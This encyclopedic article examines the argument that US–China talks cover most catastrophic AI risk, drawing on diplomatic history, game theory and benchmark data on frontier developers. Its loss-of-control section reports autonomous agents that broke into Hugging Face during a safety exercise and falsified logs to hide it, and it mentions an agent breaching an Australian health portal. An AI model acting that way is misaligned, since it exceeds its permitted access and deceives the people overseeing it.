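# The frontier-duopoly argument for direct US–China talks on AI risk

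## The US–China talks on AI and the terms used

The frontier-duopoly argument is a case for direct talks between the United States and China on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its premises are that American and Chinese firms build nearly all of the most capable AI models and that the two countries control most of the computing power such models need. It concludes that a bilateral channel between the two governments covers most of the catastrophic risk from AI. A bilateral channel can be any standing arrangement between them on AI, from a line for incident alerts to negotiated limits. Coverage means the share of catastrophic AI risk that the two governments could prevent by acting on what they agree.

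The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2024. The talks lapsed, then resumed in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a chemistry question and operate a web browser, whereas older systems did a single job. The capability cut-off is a choice. A strict one includes only a handful of firms, and loosening it adds more firms and countries.

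Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the computing capacity those chips provide. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of these chips working together, far more than running a finished model for one user.

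An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough chips can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Officials often call these models open-source. Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account.

### Misuse, loss of control and military crisis

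Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and it has three sources. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI model to do harm. The usual worry is non-state actors, meaning criminal, terrorist or other private groups that act without a government's authority. A terrorist group might, for example, use a model to develop a pathogen that doctors can neither detect nor treat. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, names this danger alongside cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*).

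Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they fail to stop it in time. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report of a small case in 2026, in which nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI models and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but people fear similar behaviour from a more capable system with access to, say, a power grid.

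In a military crisis, AI could speed up armed forces' decisions so much that a machine's mistake starts or widens a war before anyone has checked it. For instance, a warning system might classify a naval exercise as an attack, and a commander with minutes to decide might follow its recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes this kind of reliance on machines under wartime pressure in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger a war, so the example here is only a sketch.

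### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that experts from their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its internet regulator, its planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes an exchange of views, with no commitments. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against Washington's "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Sullivan concedes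 that the session produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

Biden and Xi made the first substantive joint statement on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima, Peru. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The two countries had not made this statement together before, Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

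That sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials are sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing Beijing took a different position from Moscow. The leaders also spoke of developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The American readout contains no way for either side to check on the other, and no account of what human control requires when a person acts on a machine's advice.

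The next step came eighteen months later, in May 2026, when President Donald Trump travelled to Beijing. It was the first visit by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The following week, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would open a dialogue on it, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026) reported. In late July the two sides had still not set dates, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

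On Sunday, September 20, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (AP, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The proposal did not include chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). "First" here refers to the new series and does not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

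Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments issued short, almost identical texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both. The two countries said they would have a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

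Washington calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. Elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's text and *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, use "artificial intelligence" instead.

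In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share what they had learned about checking powerful models ahead of launch and about making sure that people stay in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was one government's expectation, and it goes beyond the September texts, which mention neither testing nor releases.

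Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

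Bessent's two phrases set different thresholds, since most military decisions are not major actions. Neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human participation would suffice or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It is therefore less well documented than the narrower point in the Lima sentence, which both governments put in writing in 2024, because it comes from an American official's television interview in 2026.

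Both governments have confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue and are preparing for it through the trade consultations, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and He lead the two sides, so the officials in charge are the ones who negotiate tariffs, whereas the Geneva delegations came largely from foreign-policy and technology offices. The tariff truce between the countries lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to decide on the import-duty cuts and the fate of the truce.

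### What would set off an alert, and who would answer

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Bessent's proposal in September concerned incidents that could affect national security, and in November he spoke of serious incidents. The specialists VOA interviewed differ on what would count. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage. His example is an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that puts a hospital out of service.

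The choice of test affects which incidents count. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. That incident would not meet Triolo's test, because the portal belongs to neither the US nor China.

The September texts do not name an office to run the channel on either side or require either side to reply. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies, and he notes that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. One office could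 hardly handle all of these in the same way, since an accident requires engineers and a suspected attack requires people with authority over armed forces.

### Four things a channel can do

Sending alerts is the only function on which the two governments have a written agreement. If an AI agent from an American laboratory got loose and damaged a Chinese port's computers, Beijing might take the damage for an attack and retaliate. An alert from Washington would give Beijing an explanation to weigh, and perhaps technical details to help its engineers stop the agent. An alert cannot undo the damage, and the sender has to admit a failure to a rival. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

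Before a model is released, evaluators can test whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, breaks into computers or evades its supervisors. The two governments could compare how they run such tests without handing over the models, and each would still decide for itself what to do with a bad result. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), goes further and proposes that the next topic be developers' duties before they release a system.

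Keeping dangerous capability from non-state actors would require more from both sides, because they would have to impose limits on their own companies and customers. For example, they could restrict who can rent large amounts of compute or hold back the weights of models that fail a safety test. The official texts include no such measures, but the subject has come up. Bessent said of Chinese officials, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", as quoted in The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. His other remarks sound less like the start of a joint policy. On 20 November he blamed "the Chinese models" for any AI-based attack and called American leadership the best defence against them, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

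Limiting development would mean that both governments stop their developers from building or releasing systems above some threshold, and that each can verify the other's restraint. Sullivan sees verification as one reason nuclear arms control is an imperfect model. Missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, but an inspector would struggle to count algorithms, let alone discern everything each one can do. The pledges on nuclear and military decisions restrict what armed forces may delegate to a machine but leave developers free to build it.

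The American side has shown little interest in limits on development. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump spoke after Shenzhen of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations", but said he would reject rules that "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel, VOA reported, that China is still near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

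## The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the frontier-duopoly argument has four premises:

1. The gravest AI risks come from frontier models and large stocks of compute.
2. American and Chinese firms build nearly all frontier models.
3. The United States and China control most of the world's compute.
4. Each government can make its own firms act on what the two governments agree.

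The conclusion is that a bilateral channel covers most catastrophic AI risk.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made an early version of the argument in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2023). They wrote that no country besides the United States and China had the people, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. This combines the premises about models and compute, but it is stronger than either because it means that no other country could build such models, while the premises are only that few others do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* makes the milder claim that the AI world is "currently bipolar".

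Kissinger and Allison limited their claim to "this moment" and wrote of a "narrow window", which suggests they did not expect the situation to last. The leading Chinese companies they named were Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Fifteen months later DeepSeek, a Chinese firm missing from their list, released a model that competed with the best American ones and cost a fraction as much to train, as Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) recounts. The premise about models still held because DeepSeek happened to be Chinese too.

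### What happens when a premise fails

The argument assumes that the gravest risks come from frontier models. If they do not, it hardly matters who builds those models. Suppose a two-year-old model running on a few dozen rented chips could guide a small group through making a pathogen. Many firms and universities around the world could supply such a model, and an agreement about the frontier would not cover them. The premise is most likely to hold in the first months after a new capability appears, before other developers catch up.

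Washington and Beijing might agree that their firms will hold back any model that can plan attacks on power grids. If a laboratory in Paris or Seoul built a model as capable as any in San Francisco or Hangzhou, the agreement would keep that capability out of circulation only until the outside laboratory released its model. How much this matters depends on the risk. A military crisis between the United States and China would remain a problem for those two governments even if other countries built equally capable models. Terrorists, however, could get the capability from a single laboratory outside the agreement.

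The two countries' share of compute matters to the argument mainly as a reason to expect the premise about models to stay true. A country without a frontier model can try to build one only if it has enough chips. If the United States and China held only half of the world's compute, their firms might still build nearly all frontier models in 2026, but there would be little reason to expect the same in 2028.

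Kissinger and Allison support the premise about government control least. They point out that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private companies are driving AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design regulations. If that is right, the two governments could sign an agreement that their own firms' work has already made outdated. Even the incident channel depends on this premise. Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to make its firms report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

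Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because the two countries' share of frontier models can differ from their share of the risk. If American and Chinese firms built 95 of the world's 100 frontier models under strict safeguards, and firms elsewhere published the weights of the other five with no safeguards, those five could account for most of the danger from terrorists.

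Coverage counts what the two governments could prevent, so the conclusion can also be true even if the channel prevents nothing, because the governments may not agree on anything useful. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article by a participant in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, describes how differently the two sides understand "AI safety". The Chinese experts mostly raise existing issues such as chip restrictions, model registration and content rules, while the Americans mostly raise catastrophic risks and the possibility that people lose control of future AI agents.

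The two sides show signs of moving closer. Scott Singer, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says that both now recognize the most extreme risks. His *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) cites tests for extreme risks by Shanghai AI Lab. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said the results were similar to his own company's.

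### Enough, necessary or the best place to start

People who favour the talks draw three conclusions of different strength from the same facts. The strongest is that an agreement between the US and China would be enough. A weaker one is that no solution can work without both of them. The weakest is that the two should go first and others should join later.

Almost nobody in this debate says that two-party talks are enough. Kissinger and Allison wrote that US–Chinese discussions "will form only part of the emerging global conversation on AI", and they wanted an international agency to follow. Singer writes that the two countries "will not be able to make AI safe on their own". His example is better physical security at biological laboratories, which would be needed worldwide. The Economist's phrase "the world's two AI superpowers", quoted by Al Majalla, describes how concentrated the industry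 is but doesn't establish what the two governments can achieve.

American officials come closest to treating bilateral talks as the end point, though they do not claim that the talks would solve the problem. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bessent described a modest purpose for the dialogue, saying it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

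The claim that both countries are necessary needs much less evidence. It requires only that each country could supply a dangerous capability on its own, and it would remain true even if ten others could too. Geopolitechs explains why Washington might believe it, using the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If only one of the two countries locked such models away, criminals and terrorists could get an equivalent from the other. Singer similarly says that there are kinds of misuse that "neither government can contain alone".

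This shows that both governments have to act, but they could do so without a channel between them. Each could pass its own laws, or both could join an arrangement at the United Nations. Geopolitechs also gives a more self-interested reason for Washington to want an agreement. Safety reviews before release would slow American firms and help Chinese ones catch up, so Washington would want Beijing to impose similar reviews. Some Chinese observers suspect that the United States usually asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

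Most proponents therefore say that the two countries are the best place to start. Kissinger and Allison proposed formal negotiations "initially among countries with advanced AI programs", with a global order "in the longer run". Singer says that the United States and China have to "build the foundation for everyone else". Chinese officials accept that starting point and already have a view of what should follow. Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries "have both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

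The two governments thus agree on the first step but disagree about whether others should follow. Taking that first step might make later ones harder. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts worry a US–Chinese "G2" would weaken Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries. Those countries might also see little reason to adopt rules that two rivals had written without them.

Another argument for talks does not depend on the four premises. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". Her reasoning would hold even if a dozen countries led in AI. She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them, which gives Beijing little reason to be open.

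### Why two countries can gain without the rest

The argument draws on the theory of collective action. In a collective action problem, everybody gains if the group acts, but each member would rather leave the burden to the others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often solve such problems when large ones fail. A member with a large enough share of the benefit may gain even if it bears the whole burden alone. In a group of a few members, the others also notice when one stops contributing.

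In a 1973 article about hockey helmets and other everyday choices, the economist Thomas Schelling defined k as the smallest number of people who must cooperate to be better off than if nobody had cooperated, even though everyone else carries on as before. The frontier-duopoly argument comes close to claiming that k is two for AI risk, provided that the two are the United States and China.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI will cause 100 units of expected damage a year if nobody acts. The United States would suffer 30 units, China 30 and the rest of the world 40. American developers create 50% of the risk, Chinese developers 40% and all others 10%. A government can remove the risk from its own developers, but it would lose 20 units a year through lower sales and slower progress.

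| Who restrains its developers | Risk removed | Net gain for the United States | Net gain for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| United States only | 50% | −5 | +15 |
| China only | 40% | +12 | −8 |
| Both | 90% | +7 | +7 |

If the United States acts alone, it halves its own damage, saving 15 units, but gives up 20 to do so. China would lose even more by acting alone. If both act, each saves 27 units and gives up 20, so both gain even though no other country acts. The rest of the world saves 36 units without giving up anything. Olson also noticed this pattern and described a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

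The table also shows why either side might cheat. Once the United States restrains its developers, China gets 15 units a year by doing nothing and 7 by keeping the agreement, so a year of cheating gains it 8 units. If Washington finds out and ends its own restraint, China loses 7 units in every later year. Cheating therefore leaves China worse off if Washington can detect it and the agreement would otherwise have lasted at least two more years. It becomes attractive if Beijing can hide it or expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway. The same reasoning applies to Washington. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers doubt that American commitments will last, since Congress or a later administration could undo them.

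The two powers can lose the gain from an agreement if outsiders' share of the risk grows. In the example, the two powers have to remove at least two thirds of the risk for each to recover its 20 units. If outsiders account for 30% of the risk, each power still gains one unit. Once the outsiders' share passes a third, each power loses more from the agreement than it gains, and neither has a reason to sign.

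Restraint can also shift risk to other countries. When American and Chinese firms stop selling a capability, buyers may turn to a firm in a third country, and investors and engineers may follow them. If half of the removed risk reappears abroad, the agreement removes 45% of the risk instead of 90%. Each power then saves 13.5 units but gives up 20, which leaves it worse off than if it had done nothing. The outsiders' share of the risk was only 10% when the agreement began, so no one could have foreseen this from a count of frontier models at the time.

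The example assumes that risk adds up, so that 90% of the developers account for 90% of the danger. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a case where protection does not add up. Each landowner on a low, round island builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest. Two owners who hold 90% of the shore gain nothing from an excellent wall if their neighbours build none. Keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists looks more like protecting the island than like adding up shares of risk. An agreement between the two countries could still delay the danger if outsiders need months or years to reach the same capability.

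### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Kissinger and Allison took their main evidence that two rivals can cooperate from the Cold War. Allison repeated the comparison in *National Insecurity of AI* (2024), calling nuclear weapons the most recent analogous case of a technology that let governments kill millions. The historian Niall Ferguson also wants the kind of arms control that "stabilized the Cold War" (*AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, 2026).

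The nuclear case fits the theory very well on concentration. Kissinger and Allison put the two superpowers' arsenals at more than 60,000 weapons at their height, when Britain, France and China had a few hundred each. Al Majalla notes that these and other countries built their own bombs without ending the dominance of the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither superpower had to worry that limiting its missiles would send customers to a supplier in a third country.

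Each side could also see much of what the other had. The superpowers agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, so treaties could limit and later reduce the number of missile launchers. Kissinger and Allison concede, as Sullivan does, that AI would be much harder to check.

Kissinger had been more pessimistic in 2019, when he said, "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). A nuclear power loses little by letting its rival count its missiles, since the rival has to know about them to be deterred, but a government that reveals how its AI system works may lose its advantage. The 2023 article does not solve this problem. It proposes an advisory group of scientists and a private conversation between the two presidents, neither of which requires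 inspection.

Inspecting an AI model thoroughly would require access to its weights, code and training data. Beijing would probably refuse that access. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would be used to spy on Chinese firms. Inspectors who could only question the finished model would learn less, and might not be able to tell whether the other side was keeping its promises. In the numerical example, a side does better by cheating in this situation.

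Unlike nuclear warheads, AI also has ordinary uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls an absolute ban on military AI probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available and has countless civilian applications. Many proposed limits on AI would cause developers to lose customers, whereas no company ever lost customers because its government limited warheads. The example therefore charges each government 20 units a year.

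The superpowers also did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons by themselves. Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited only their own arsenals. To keep the bomb from other countries, they needed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which 186 countries have pledged not to build nuclear weapons, by Kissinger and Allison's count. The two powers brought the treaty about, but it depended on other countries signing it. For AI, the closest parallel is keeping dangerous capability from new states and non-state actors. The nuclear record is therefore much better evidence that two powers are a good place to start than that they are enough.

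This history also offers evidence against starting with talks among all countries. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Kissinger and Allison use this to argue that a global AI regulator or a halt to development would fail too, because leading states would have to give up sovereignty. But the first treaties to limit the superpowers' missiles and missile defences came in 1972, 23 years after the Soviet Union got the bomb, and Kissinger and Allison themselves say that AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations.

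Some of those agreements have since collapsed. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* lists the 2019 American withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and Russia's suspension of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons.

Finally, the Soviet Union did not need American parts to build its bombs, whereas Chinese AI developers want American chips that Washington restricts. The Strategist, an Australian think tank's magazine, replied to Kissinger's proposal with *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, which doubts that Washington can persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of AI while American export controls target China. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, but he thinks the two sides can set the dispute aside and expects shared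 fear of extreme risks to be reason enough to talk. That may be hard, since by his own account the Chinese delegation came to the 2024 Geneva meeting to get the export controls lifted. The controls remain in place. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

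## Who builds frontier models

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models released by developers in the United States in 2025 and 30 by developers in China. South Korea follows with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each.

The two countries account for 80 of the 89 models in those figures, or 90%. Their share is 84% of Stanford HAI's total of 95 models for the year. The country chart covers selected places, so at least six models came from somewhere else or have no recorded country.

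Even 84% may be too high, because Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors has an institution. A model by a team in Boston and Beijing counts once for the United States and once for China, so the 80 credits may represent fewer than 80 models. But Hong Kong is Chinese territory, and adding its one model to China's raises the two shares to 91% and 85%.

The British figure depends on how Stanford HAI classifies Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's work under Google when it ranks organisations. Epoch AI, the research organisation that supplies Stanford's dataset, lists DeepMind's models as both American and British in its own ranking of capabilities. If Stanford HAI did the same with Google's 12 models, Britain would have about a dozen instead of one, and the US–Chinese share of the credits would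 fall to about 80%.

Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, looking for those that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. They keep adding older models, so the count for a given year changes. Choosing by hand probably favours developers who publish in English and whose work other researchers already cite.

Notable models also aren't necessarily frontier models. Alibaba had 11 models on the 2025 list and Anthropic had seven, but few people would conclude that Alibaba was ahead. LG's research arm had four, as many as DeepSeek, and the University of Illinois had three, as many as Meta. The count measures how many notable models a country produced, while the frontier-duopoly argument depends on how capable they are.

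### Training compute

Adding up the models' training compute reduces this problem, because small research models then hardly matter. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg did this with Epoch AI's dataset, dividing each joint model's compute equally among its countries. He found that the United States and China account for "nearly all" of the estimated training compute. Models from other countries tend to be small, so this share fits the premise better than the 84% does.

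The two countries' shares of that total are very unequal. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) for xAI's Grok 4, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 33 times as much compute as Alibaba's model and about 120 times as much as Moonshot's. Epoch AI marks the figures for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, and Stanford HAI cautions that nobody can fully confirm the comparison because American developers do not report their training compute.

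Poleg could include only models with a numerical estimate, and Epoch AI has none for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1. Most of the large models missing from his total are probably American. If so, the two countries' joint share is higher than his chart shows, and the United States accounts for more of it. The United States is far ahead of China by this measure, although Chinese firms have come close to American capabilities with much less compute.

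### How the cut-off changes the list

Test scores show more directly who is near the frontier, but how near a developer must be to count is still a judgment. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, it found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

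This is the strictest cut-off, and it excludes China. It also requires counting DeepMind as an American laboratory, because DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in Epoch AI's December table, 154.0. Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so that gap was equivalent to about seven and a half months of progress.

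A second, more recent comparison uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. In June 2026, the programmer yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used version 4.1 of the index to find, for each open-weight model, when a closed model had first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60.

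Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reported for the Korean business daily Edaily that Artificial Analysis announced scores for South Korean models on 26 August. The best, Motif 3 from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47. GPT-5.4 had passed that level by early March at the latest, nearly six months before the announcement. Motif's lag is probably under a year, unless scores rose less than a quarter as fast before March as they did from March to June. In late August Artificial Analysis was using version 4.1.1 of the index, a minor revision, so a difference of a point or two between the June and August scores means little.

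| Cut-off | Countries with a frontier model | Model that adds the last country | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | none |
| Within four months | United States, China | GLM-5.2 | 51 | 3.4 months |
| Within a year | United States, China, probably South Korea | Motif 3 | 47 | about six months or more |

France, Canada and others might also qualify for the last row. Kim reports that the two highest-scoring models from outside the United States and China were both Korean, Motif 3 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4, which scored 42. Every other country's best model therefore scored 42 or less, but that does not show how many months behind it was.

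In the summer of 2026, the frontier contained exactly two countries only if the cut-off was between about three and a half and about six months behind the leader. The risks themselves give no reason to choose a cut-off in that narrow range.

Under the strictest cut-off for frontier models, a dangerous new ability appears first in an American model, and Washington can deal with it by regulating American companies. An agreement with Beijing begins to matter only a few months after release, when a Chinese developer reaches the same level.

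Judging roughly from the scores, if Washington alone held a capability back, a Chinese firm would supply it about three and a half months later. If both governments agreed to hold it back, the next supplier would be South Korean, after about six months or perhaps as much as a year. Beijing's participation would therefore add roughly two to eight months. That could be long enough to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, but hardly long enough to protect every country against a new pathogen.

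The estimate assumes that followers would keep their present pace after the leaders stopped releasing models. They might slow down, because they learn a good deal from the leaders' published weights and from their models' answers. The agreement would then gain more time than estimated. The estimate also treats capability as a single quantity. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A model could be a year behind on that average and much closer in one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers.

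Even with the loosest cut-off in the table, most of the developers are in the US or China. But talks between those two countries leave out at least one government whose firms could supply the same capability, and terrorists may need only one supplier.

### When China is level with the United States

Other measures have at times put China first. Lynch (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Index*, an article on Stanford's website, that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". She adds that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Epoch AI never ranked a Chinese model first.

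The rankings differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines test results, while Stanford HAI also cites a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. In that ranking, four companies were within 25 Elo points of each other. By the usual Elo formula, a model 25 points ahead wins about 54% of its comparisons. If voters can barely tell two models' answers apart, the ranking will be close even if one model is much better at hard problems that few voters ask about.

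Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is harder to dismiss because it tests models on practical work from 44 occupations, such as drawing a stage plan for a touring band. In late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856. Each score has a margin of error of more than 25 points, so the order could easily be reversed. Twelve of the top 15 entries came from American developers and three from Chinese developers, though several were the same model at different settings. None came from OpenAI, which shows how much a single test can miss.

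On this benchmark, the US and China both remain at the frontier even under the strictest cut-off. Supporters of talks can therefore cite a test that puts China level with the US, while opponents can cite the Epoch index to argue that the frontier is American. The evidence supports the more limited claim that Chinese models are within months of the best American ones and have caught up on some kinds of work.

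### Laboratories in other countries

Mistral AI, in Paris, is the best-known developer in continental Europe. Its strongest model, Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, scores 26 on version 5.0.2 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Mistral's next-best family, Medium 3.5, scores 5. The 26 is not comparable with Motif's 47, which comes from a different version of the index, because Artificial Analysis replaced almost all the tests or made them harder between the two versions. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

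Epoch AI's data show more clearly how far Mistral usually trails the leading models. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, about eight months after OpenAI's o1-mini passed that level in September 2024. In August 2026, before Large 4 came out, no French model scored above 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, so all of them were at least 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.

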